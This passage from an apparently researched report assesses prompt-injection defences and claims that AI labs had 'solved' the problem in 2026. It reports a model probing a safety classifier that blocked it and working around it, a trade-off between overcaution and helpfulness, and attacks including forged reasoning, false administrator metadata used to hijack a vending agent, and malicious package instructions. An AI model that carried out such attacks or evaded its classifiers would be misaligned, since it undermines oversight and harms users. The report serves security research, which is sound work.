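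During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell as the defender learned to resist one trick and rose again as the attacker found another. Plain attempts to override system messages appeared early, and forged reasoning appeared later. In another run, OpenAI trained only the attacker, which became good at breaking the defender it had practised on but did worse against other defenders.

Two of the paper's experiments isolate parts of the method. In the first, OpenAI let an untrained attacker query a GPT-5 model a fixed number of times. The attacker succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each reply than when it used the same number of queries on independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. The email challenge had not settled whether revising attacks in this way helps.

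The second experiment varied the attacker used to train a small GPT-5 model. Two attackers had fixed weights. One could not query the defender, while the other could query it and revise its attacks, much like the attacker in *IH-Challenge*. The third attacker learned through self-play. The defender trained against it improved fastest and was the most robust on direct injections that OpenAI had held out. This supports the view that a learning attacker is more useful for training than a fixed one. However, the paper's text does not give the size of the difference, and the experiment did not cover indirect injections.

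For the full version, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published reinforcement learning run for safety.

### GPT-Red and human attackers

GPT-Red had an 84% success rate against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people, in scenarios from Gray Swan's competition. The researchers removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it couldn't test its attacks, and much better when it could try them on GPT-5.1 and revise them. GPT-Red did better still. Much of the advantage over people therefore came from the tools and from repeated testing and revision, which a general-purpose model could also use.

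The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human attackers. They didn't know which model they were attacking, and GPT-Red could write programs to automate its search. In one direct test, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attacks or scenarios that GPT-Red would never consider.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system that it had only incomplete information about. An AI agent built by Andon Labs ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and took customers' requests through Slack. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three goals. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. It did this with false metadata that identified the sender as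 a trusted administrator. This false claim of authority worked after many trials in the simulation, whereas bare claims of authority had failed against Fiu.

GPT-Red's training also seems to matter on harder tasks. OpenAI had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 try to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios, using the same tools. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran each attacker only three times.

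### How much of GPT-5.6's resistance came from GPT-Red

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. It measured how often each attack in a set worked against an existing model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. At least some attacks therefore existed before GPT-5.6 trained on them. GPT-Red certainly learned through self-play, but GPT-5.6 may have learned largely from saved attacks, as Qwen did in the SecPO study.

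OpenAI's tests on held-out material show that GPT-5.6's resistance extended beyond its training examples. Besides the stronger attacks, OpenAI held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89%. When OpenAI reran the human attacks saved from Gray Swan's 2025 competition, none worked.

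GPT-Red's own success rate against GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios was below 4%. This can't be compared with its 84% against GPT-5.1 to measure progress, because one figure is a percentage of attempts and the other is a percentage of scenarios. Results from the human-written attacks are easier to interpret, but those attacks were fixed and were not written to target GPT-5.6.

None of these tests includes a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues instead compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which had hierarchy training but was not trained against a strong automated attacker. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of forged-reasoning attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. GPT-Red is a plausible main cause, since its training produced many attacks of this type. But the models are several generations apart, and GPT-5.6 may also reason better about what it reads.

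OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as an earlier model on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark. According to The Hacker News (2026), the earlier model was GPT-5.5, released four months before. A shorter gap leaves less room for unrelated changes. However, OpenAI had trained every production model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. The improvement therefore reflects training against a stronger attacker instead of a weaker one, along with everything else that changed between the models. It is little evidence of how much training against such an attacker helps compared with not doing so.

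Some of the direct tests also measure something other than resistance to unauthorised orders. In one example, a system message forbids emojis and symbols, and the user asks for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counts Chinese characters as a violation, so the attack succeeds if the model replies in Chinese, which most people would consider reasonable. OpenAI says its attackers often exploit ambiguities like this, and one of its six direct benchmarks consists of such cases. A higher score on that benchmark might mean that the model has learned what the checking program counts as a violation.

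Wallace and colleagues say they measured whether GPT-5.6 refused too much, but they report no figures. In *IH-Challenge*, leaving out one kind of task made the model studied there more robust but considerably less helpful. The published scores for GPT-5.6 don't rule out a similar trade-off.

Wallace and colleagues write that robustness is far from solved. GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. It can change only one tool result or a small set of files, so an attacker who controls several web pages could combine them in ways its training never covered.

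### Google's training and the layers around it

Google has also fine-tuned Gemini on injections and tested Gemini 2.5 with attacks that adapt to it. Independent results suggest that a persistent attacker could still succeed. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search attack broke Gemini 2.5 Pro as easily as Llama 3.3, which had no special defence. Gemini might have been even easier to break without Google's training.

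In June 2025, Google presented adversarial training as one part of a wider strategy for protecting Gemini in its consumer app and office software. According to The Hacker News (2025), the strategy aimed to make attacks harder, more expensive and more complex. It also includes classifiers that filter out malicious instructions, and Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues' search attack later defeated Spotlighting in most cases.

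Google also keeps training the layers of defence around Gemini. In an account of its office software, Google describes generating many variants of each new attack, retraining its detectors on some of them and holding back the rest for testing. It uses the same variants to improve the instructions for the other language models it uses as defences. Only a separate step, which Google calls model hardening, applies to Gemini itself.

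This makes it hard to credit Gemini's training for any improvement in the product. If fewer injections succeed in Gmail after an update, the cause could be a better detector, a better prompt or a more resistant model. Held-back variants of a known attack are also a fairly easy test, as the results for StruQ and Meta-SecAlign showed. Gemini 3 Pro's improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the saved competition attacks is more useful evidence because that test excludes filters, but it compares two generations of model.

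### Anthropic's simulated web pages

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described three ways it protects its browser agent from prompt injection. It uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for recognising and refusing injections in simulated web content, even when they sound urgent or authoritative. Classifiers scan the untrusted content Claude reads and adjust Claude's behaviour when they detect an attack. Human testers look for attacks that the training and classifiers miss.

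Anthropic's description leaves out two details that matter a lot in the research on open models. Anthropic does not say whether the injections adapt to Claude as it trains, so this may or may not be adversarial training in the strict sense. It also does not say whether Claude must finish the user's task to earn the reward. OpenAI requires this of its defenders, which discourages them from giving up on any page that looks suspicious.

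The chart that supplied Opus 4.5's browser rates also covers three other models, all tested against an attacker that tries and combines known techniques. It gives a clean measurement of the safeguards, because each model appears with and without them:

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
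| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards cut Sonnet 4's attack success rate by about 86%. Switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 without the safeguards cut it by 42%. Training against injections can account for at most that 42% reduction, unless other changes made Opus easier to attack. Opus is also a larger model, and Anthropic did not publish results for a version without the injection training. Sonnet did not improve between versions 4 and 4.5.

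Later results show that not every change between models should be credited to this training. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8, plausibly because of better training, but Mythos 5 had done far worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic presumably did not stop training against injections between the two Mythos models, so other changes to a model can evidently outweigh the training's benefit.

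Anthropic wrote in the same post that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI's results with GPT-Red, eight months later, challenge this claim for known scenarios with a fixed goal, but not for finding new kinds of scenario, where Wallace and colleagues also expect people to have an advantage.

### What outsiders cannot test

OpenAI has released the *IH-Challenge* tasks and the programs that grade them, so other researchers can repeat that training on open-weight models. Outsiders can attack the flagship models, but they have no versions without the injection training for comparison. OpenAI also keeps its agents' full reasoning secret, which deprives attackers of useful feedback but also prevents independent researchers from giving the attackers they use for testing the same information OpenAI gives its own.

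Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since attackers could practise on published injections and developers could train on a published test. But a company could show how much its training helps without releasing any attacks. It could train two copies of a model, one without the injections, and publish the attack success rate and utility of both with safeguards off. This would be expensive for a flagship model because the injections are mixed into the rest of its reinforcement learning, so the company would have to repeat the whole run. A smaller model would cost much less, as OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5-Mini showed, although the result might not carry over to a larger one.

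## Claims in 2026 that the problem is solved

The strongest claims of 2026 appeared in headlines and in remarks by developers' staff. The formal documents behind them were worded more carefully. Most of the claims are based on a few tests in which no attack succeeded.

### How the claim about Opus 5 grew

In its July system card, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 the most robust model it had evaluated on Gray Swan's benchmark of saved attacks. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but this result depended on auto mode and was the same for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.

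Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote at the launch that Opus 5 was "our least prompt injectable model yet" and that this excited him more than its benchmark scores. Willison (2026) reposted the remark on 25 July. The claim about prompt injection holds for the Gray Swan benchmark and the graphical-interface test. Without safeguards, though, attacks succeeded more often against Opus 5 than against Sonnet 5 in the browser, and more often than against either Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 in coding.

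Cherny went further, writing that the success rate drops to "~0" when Anthropic combines a well-trained model with its probes and with auto mode in Claude Code. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes the passage. The system card's tests don't quite support this claim. Anthropic tested auto mode on browser tasks in a different product, Claude Cowork. Its coding test used the probes without auto mode, and attackers still succeeded in four of the 40 scenarios.

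The Decoder then ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article is accurate and explains that no attacks succeeded only when auto mode was on. Someone who read only the headline would credit the model with a result that depended on the software around it, and would assume that a result from 129 scenarios applied to the whole web.

In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier drew a narrower conclusion from the same card. He wrote that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

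### The case for auto mode

Some of the strongest claims were about auto mode rather than any model. In a public interview in July, Willison asked two members of the Claude Code team how Anthropic's staff ran the agent safely. One of them, Cat Wu, replied that almost everyone there used auto mode and that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". She promised evidence within weeks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from a company called Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, on Claude Code and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic had never seen the scenarios. A successful attack would have stolen data, committed fraud or phished for credentials.

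| Agent and model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models (average) | No added safeguards | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The second row is the most impressive. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models' training was their only defence. The attackers had optimised their texts against Opus 4.7, an older Claude model, which if anything should have made the test harder for Claude than for Sol. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, so Sol's figure in that mode may already have been out of date.

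The same row also shows that this test reveals little about auto mode, because only about two attacks got past the models and auto mode had almost nothing left to block. Other tests in the post were more demanding. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier that reviews the agent's actions missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7%.

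In another study, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and approved or rejected its actions. Once per session, the researchers replaced a request with a plainly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and the study covered dangerous commands in general, not just those caused by prompt injection. Even so, the gap is wide, and Anthropic's usage data also suggest that people miss dangerous commands, since Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests.

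Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote on X that Anthropic should have called the post "defeating the lethal trifecta". That is Willison's name for the combination of an agent's access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and ability to send data out, which together are enough for an attacker to steal data through an injection. But the post ends by warning that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommending that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

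Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step, but wanted more independent confirmation of the other claims. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop a malicious software package with instructions in its documentation for the agent to fetch some files before running the tests, using a tool that actually steals data. The intruder in the Cline case had used much the same trick. Anthropic later announced, on 22 October, that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

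### Google and OpenAI in the autumn

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and gave it first to a small group of cybersecurity specialists. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Google claims a 0% attack success rate on a benchmark of hidden instructions. Newsbricks' *Gemini 4 Carbon Launched With Advanced AI Cybersecurity* identifies the benchmark as Gray Swan's and gives a rate of 0.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released weeks earlier. If the benchmark is the set of 1,130 attacks that Anthropic uses and Google ran each attack once, about eight worked on Argon and none on Carbon.

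Google made the modest claim that Carbon is better at resisting prompt injection, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon*. The launch message from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, lists scores for finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws but does not mention prompt injection. In April, Adam Gavish of Google's security team had written in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that this is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

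OpenAI has also claimed progress but not a solution. Its safety overview describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. In its last general statement about prompt injection, from December 2025, OpenAI compared it to scams and social engineering, which nobody expects to end. Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers* quotes the comparison.

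### What a clean result covers

Attacks that never succeed in a test may still succeed occasionally. By the calculation given earlier, an attacker could break up to 2.3% of scenarios like Anthropic's 129, up to about 4% of those like Trajectory Labs' 72, and up to about 10% of those like the 28 in Gray Swan's benchmark. These limits also assume that the attacker keeps using the same kind of attack.

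The SecPO study shows what can happen when that assumption fails. Chen and colleagues tested their trained Qwen model on 949 injected cases from AgentDojo and 560 from AgentDyn, all with fixed attack texts, and no attack succeeded. Those results alone would make the model look as secure as any announced in 2026, but the attacker with 800 attempts per task still hijacked it in seven of 80 AgentDojo cases.

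Something similar happened to Carbon. The security company PromptArmor builds its test, FrontierBreach, by planting attacks in long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. It bases the attacks on ones its own researchers have found in real products. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives these success rates:

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
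|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

All the published percentages fit a total of 210 trials, which would make Carbon's 2.4% only five successes. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises FrontierBreach as the only benchmark known to break Carbon, so it had a strong incentive to look for attacks that worked, as a real attacker would. The ranking compares models, so the 10.0% for Opus 5 doesn't contradict the zeros that Anthropic measured with auto mode on. It does show that a success rate of 0.2% per attempt can become much higher with a different set of attacks.

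### Rehberger's attack on auto mode

On 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that he could get Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's program in up to 80% of runs. Willison (2026), who considers him one of the most credible people in the field, publicised the finding the next day.

The 80% comes from only five runs. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Rehberger tried three configurations five times each, and the attack worked three, three and four times. Four successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%, and Rehberger warned against reading his figures as a general success rate. But one reproducible success is enough to refute the claim that Anthropic had mitigated every attack, whatever the exact rate.

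It is less clear whether the attack refutes a claim about prompt injection. A reader of the programmers' forum Lobste.rs objected that the model never follows an instruction from the attacker, but makes a series of reasonable decisions in surroundings that the attacker has arranged so that those decisions do harm. Willison agreed on 30 August and called it a "confused environment attack". It is not prompt injection by his definition or the one used here, but it might be under OWASP's 2026 definition, which is based on an attack's effect.

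Rehberger's finding therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's measured rates for prompt injection, but it does refute the broader claim that someone can safely leave an agent to read strangers' files unattended. Chen and colleagues had already raised the same concern about agents misled by a false bug report, and probes that look for injected instructions offer no obvious protection against this problem.

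Anthropic's reply is known only through Rehberger's account, which Crosley summarises. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", a category for findings that it doesn't treat as vulnerabilities. It described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said it doesn't expect the classifier to catch a determined attack made of individually harmless steps. It said real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting the agent's network access.

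Rehberger thinks this reply is hard to reconcile with the publicity given to the 0% result. Crosley considers the reply honest and the publicity a mistake. The reply is a weaker claim about auto mode than Wu and Shihipar had made, and many users who found auto mode switched on by default in August probably heard only their stronger claims. On 1 September Anthropic stopped auto mode from approving certain risky actions on its own, including some attempts to fetch cloud credentials, but it did not claim in the release notes that this would stop Rehberger's attack.

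### The cost to legitimate work

A claim to have solved the problem also needs figures for utility, and Anthropic's tables for Opus 5 list attacks only.

Anthropic offers indirect evidence for auto mode. Team and enterprise users who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes, though they may have been heavier users already. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but it doesn't say how many blocks were mistaken. If most were, nearly one session in ten would contain a false alarm. The agent often finds another route after a block, and it goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

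A mistaken block can stop an agent from shutting down an attack. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the attacker's program and tried to stop it, but auto mode refused the command. A safeguard that often blocks honest work also gives a capable agent practice at getting past safeguards. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes an early version of the model that ran into a false alarm from a classifier checking its code. The model ran the classifier itself, tested parts of its input to find what had set off the alarm, and worked around it.

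AgentDyn is a good test for this kind of loss of utility, because an overcautious model will fail tasks that depend on acting on what it reads. In Chen and colleagues' tests of their own models, SecPO training left Qwen's utility unchanged and cut the success rate of the test's fixed attacks from 22.0% to zero. The version trained with Meta-SecAlign completed three more of the 60 tasks, but attacks on it still succeeded 4.8% of the time. Running the same tasks with auto mode on and off would give an idea of how much the safeguards reduce utility.

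### Injections on the public web

If real attacks were rare or weak, a model that is still somewhat vulnerable might be good enough. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* summarises findings from Google and the security company Forcepoint, which both looked for injections on public websites in early 2026. Google searched a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, focusing on blogs, forums and comment sections and leaving out social media.

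Many of the injections were harmless, such as those telling visiting agents to tweet like a bird or to remind users to check their facts. The malicious ones were meant to manipulate search results, steal passwords or keys, or make an agent delete its user's files. Forcepoint also found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Malicious injections in Google's scans rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected shared tools.

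Nobody can calculate a success rate from these scans. The rate in deployment would be

hijacked runs ÷ runs in which an agent read an injection.

Google's count of pages containing injections doesn't show how often agents read them or how often the attacks succeed. Agents could read one such page thousands of times and never visit another. Only the companies that run the agents have records of what the agents did after reading a page, and even they would miss an attack that neither the safeguards nor the user noticed.

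The 32% is a relative increase, so the number of malicious pages could still be tiny. Forcepoint found its examples partly by searching for stock phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, which will miss an injection that reads like a setup guide. Scans of the public web also miss private email, shared documents and company chat, which an attacker targeting a particular victim would probably prefer. The lack of sophisticated campaigns could mean that such attacks aren't yet worthwhile, or that they happen somewhere Google did not look.

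### What a low rate makes reasonable

Defenders of the strong claims are right about the trend. In Anthropic's tests, attacks succeeded about a tenth as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8, released two months earlier, and the Trajectory Labs result suggests that the improvement extends to attacks Anthropic had not seen. A lower rate matters even if it never reaches zero. A user's expected loss per day is roughly

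n × q × p × c,

where n is the number of items the agent reads, q is the share that contain a competent attack, p is the chance that such an attack works, and c is the cost when it does.

If an agent reads 1,000 web pages a day, one page in 100,000 contains a competent attack, and 1% of those attacks succeed, the agent will be hijacked about once in 27 years. These inputs are invented, but they aren't absurd for a user no attacker has targeted. Few people would worry about that risk if the worst the agent could do was book the wrong hotel.

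A company with a million such users would see about 100 hijackings a day. Attackers also control q. Someone who wants the publishing credentials of a popular software project can send its agent a hundred different attacks in a week, regardless of what the average web page contains. A model that is safe enough for the traveller could therefore be far too risky for the project.

### What "solved" could mean

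In the strictest sense, prompt injection is solved when no attack can succeed. The Decoder's headline and Shihipar's remark are the public statements that come closest to claiming this, and the evidence supports neither. Attackers successfully attacked Opus 5 in coding scenarios with its probes on, and PromptArmor successfully attacked Carbon. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all written that they do not claim to have solved it in this sense.

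A security engineer might accept a lower standard and call the problem solved once a successful attack costs more than it earns. Anthropic appeals to this idea when it points out that real attackers rarely know their target's exact set-up and risk detection each time they try. That may well be true of mass attacks on ordinary users. But the tests that recorded no successful attacks allowed only ten attempts per scenario, so they are weak evidence of what a success would cost someone willing to make thousands. For the SecPO model, the published costs work out to about $1,300 per success, which is unlikely to deter someone trying to steal a company's source code, though it would deter a prankster.

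The most modest sense of "solved" is that the remaining losses are tolerable for a given use. Wu's fuller answer to Willison fits this sense best, since she compared auto mode with the average human reviewer, and by that standard Anthropic has a good case for everyday coding. Cherny's "least prompt injectable" only compares models, as do Google's and OpenAI's claims for Carbon and Astra, and such a comparison can be correct even if the problem is not solved in any sense. Whether a loss is tolerable also depends on what the agent can reach, which its owner can control more reliably than the model's behaviour. After reading Anthropic's results, Willison decided to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

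## Whether training could ever make a model immune

There are two main arguments that no amount of training can make a language model immune to prompt injection. The first is based on how the model receives its input, so it might not apply to a model built differently. The second is based on what an agent can determine about the text it reads, and it would apply even to a model that could always identify which words came from its user.

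### How databases got rid of SQL injection

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection because the comparison suggests that a similar cure might exist. He made this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by customer name, and a careless program pastes the visitor's input directly into a database query. A visitor can type a name, then a quotation mark that ends the name early, then a command to delete the table. The database receives the query and the added command as a single text and carries out both.

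With a parameterised query, the program first sends the query with a placeholder where the name should go. The database parses this text as an instruction to find the rows whose customer field equals some value, and it receives the value only afterwards. It therefore treats the quotation mark and the command as characters to compare with the stored names, finds no such customer and returns nothing. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that nobody had to get better at recognising malicious queries. Parameterised queries ended the problem in code that uses them, though many websites were slow to adopt them. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, over a decade after they were first described.

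SQL has a grammar, so a parser can fix the structure of a command before any data arrives. A language model has no equivalent step, because ordinary language has no such grammar and the data has to influence the output for the model to do tasks such as summarising an email. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into misusing its own privileges. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in other programs, but he thinks that in language models they can only reduce the risk and the damage.

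### The argument from a single sequence

The argument behind this comparison has four premises:

1. Instructions and data reach the model as one sequence.
2. The model learns to treat them differently, but nothing enforces the difference.
3. What a model learns in this way fails on some inputs.
4. A persistent attacker will find those inputs.

A developer can mark every data token so that it never reaches the model in the same form as an instruction token. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. It splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. The application decides which tokens to rotate, so nothing an attacker writes can undo the rotation.

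The researchers then gave several models of 7 to 13 billion parameters ordinary instruction training, without any attacks. Compared with the same models without the rotation, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections, but only from 45% to 36% on another. These were static attacks, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better. The rotation lets the model reliably distinguish data from other text, but the model still has to learn not to follow instructions in the data.

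Role markers raise a similar objection, because nothing guarantees that the model will follow them. Chen and colleagues note that a well-written library for formatting the model's input prevents any message from leaving its role, so text in an email cannot become a genuine system message. But attackers can still mislead the model with imitation markers or, as the work on role confusion found, with a change of style.

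Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to turn the argument into a theorem. They ask how well anyone could tell from a model's internal representations whether a piece of text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of representations are. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. A distance of 0.98 would leave an error rate of 1%.

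For single words, the overlap is obvious, because "please" has the same embedding in a system prompt and in a stranger's email. But by the later layers, a model has combined each word with its surroundings, including the role marker, and Pant and colleagues have to assume that the two groups still overlap. They found the groups only partly separated in a small Llama model, but they measured a different kind of distance, which can't establish whether the groups overlap.

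**Failure on some inputs.** Pant and colleagues also claim to prove that a model must fail on some version of an attack, because training covers a finite number of attacks while an attacker can reword, translate or encode an instruction in endless ways. This does show that good behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest, but it doesn't show that the model must fail on any of them. People learn to add from a finite number of sums and can then add numbers they have never seen.

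The property they call impossible also differs from immunity, because it requires a model to make the same decision about, say, a tool call whenever two inputs mean the same thing. A model that obeyed every stranger's orders, however they were worded, would satisfy it, and so would a model that never used its tools. The theorem shows that training alone cannot certify a model as safe. Experiments have to show whether a trained model actually has failures, and so far adaptive attackers have found some in nearly every model they have seriously tested.

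One objection accepts that failures exist but disputes how much they matter. A failure does no harm until someone finds it, and training can make finding it harder, as it did with SecPO. David C adds that an attacker will probably need several tries, so a company that records failed tool calls may notice the early ones. But a model's weights stay the same until the developer updates it, so an attack that took a lot of work to find may succeed against many customers of the same model, and the effort per victim could be small.

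Schneier linked to a paper to support his claim that prevention is impossible in general. A reader commented on his post that the paper concerned jailbreaks and did not prove this, and that other architectures seemed possible. Pant and colleagues don't prove the general claim either, and they list several designs to which their theorem does not apply. These include models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, and systems in which ordinary software decides which actions to allow.

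### The record of image classifiers

Researchers have tried for more than a decade to train such failures out of image classifiers, the longest effort of this kind. Unlike prompt injection, the problem has a precise definition. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard with entries up to 2024. In its largest category, the networks sort small photographs into ten classes, and the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

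The most robust network in that category labels 75.28% of the attacked photographs correctly. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% in 2017 with the min–max objective, against a weaker attack. That is substantial progress, but the best network still mislabels about a quarter of photographs altered in ways a person would hardly notice.

Robustness also reduced accuracy. The same network labels 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. Bunzel compared robust networks in this category with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average.

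Language models are harder to defend than image networks in one way, because an attacker can put anything in an email, and the possible attacks far outnumber slightly altered photographs. But the standard image test lets the attacker use the network's weights, which outsiders don't have for commercial language models. Training against injections also hasn't shown the same loss of usefulness, since SecPO left its models about as useful as before. Judging by the image results, training will probably leave some failures in language models too, but those results don't show how many.

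### The argument from context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data would not be enough. They draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, a patient's test result can properly go to her doctor but not to her employer. The paper applies the same test to an agent's actions.

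Suppose a user asks her assistant to handle any requests about her meetings while she travels. The assistant receives an email in a client's name asking to move Thursday's review to Friday because his flight was cancelled. The name and words are the same whether the client wrote the email or a competitor wrote it to make her miss the client on Thursday, but the assistant should move the meeting only if the client wrote it.

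The argument runs as follows:

1. A useful agent must sometimes act on claims that it reads in the data.
2. An attacker can make a false claim that looks exactly like a true one.
3. An agent that observes the same thing in two situations will behave the same way in both.
4. It must therefore sometimes obey an attacker or turn down a legitimate request.

The formal version is short. Let p be the probability that the assistant moves the meeting after reading this email. If the email is false, p is the chance that the attack succeeds. If it is genuine, 1 − p is the chance that the assistant wrongly refuses. Since

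p + (1 − p) = 1,

at least one of the two errors has a probability of 50% or more. Training can change p, but it cannot lower both errors at once. The result also holds for a model with perfect knowledge of which text is data, and for a human assistant.

The premise that identical observations lead to identical behaviour, or to identical probabilities of each behaviour if the agent chooses at random, is beyond reasonable dispute. The other two premises are open to objection. Many agents don't need to act on claims in the data. For example, an assistant that only forwards a flight number can ignore every request in the email that contains it without its user losing anything.

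Whether an attacker can imitate any genuine request depends on what the agent can check. It could confirm that the email came from the client's own mail server, look up his flight or ask the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that such checks can distinguish genuine requests from imitations, and that their theorem doesn't prove that indistinguishable cases exist in every deployment. But they argue that each check covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new ones. For example, a competitor who had broken into the client's mailbox would pass the mail server check. Asking the user about every request would work much better, but it would remove most of the benefit of having an agent manage her calendar.

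The theorem also says nothing about how often attacks occur or how much they cost. Suppose that a share q of emails like this one are false, that obeying a false one costs c, and that ignoring a genuine one costs b. Moving the meeting is the better policy if

q × c < (1 − q) × b.

An assistant that can't avoid both obeying false emails and ignoring genuine ones can still choose the option with less expected harm. Suppose one such email in 1,000 is false, and obeying it is 100 times as harmful as ignoring a genuine one. If b is the harm of ignoring a genuine email, the expected harm is 0.1b for obeying and about 1b for ignoring, so the assistant should move the meeting. If the email instead asked for a payment to a new bank account, and obeying a false one were 10,000 times as harmful as ignoring a genuine one, the expected harm of obeying would be 10b and the assistant should check first.

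### An attacker that forges the user's permission

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how well current agents judge context. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a tool for sending email, but the user asked only for a summary or something similar. An attacker model then wrote emails claiming that the assistant already had permission to reply. It had three series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios and revised the email after every failure.

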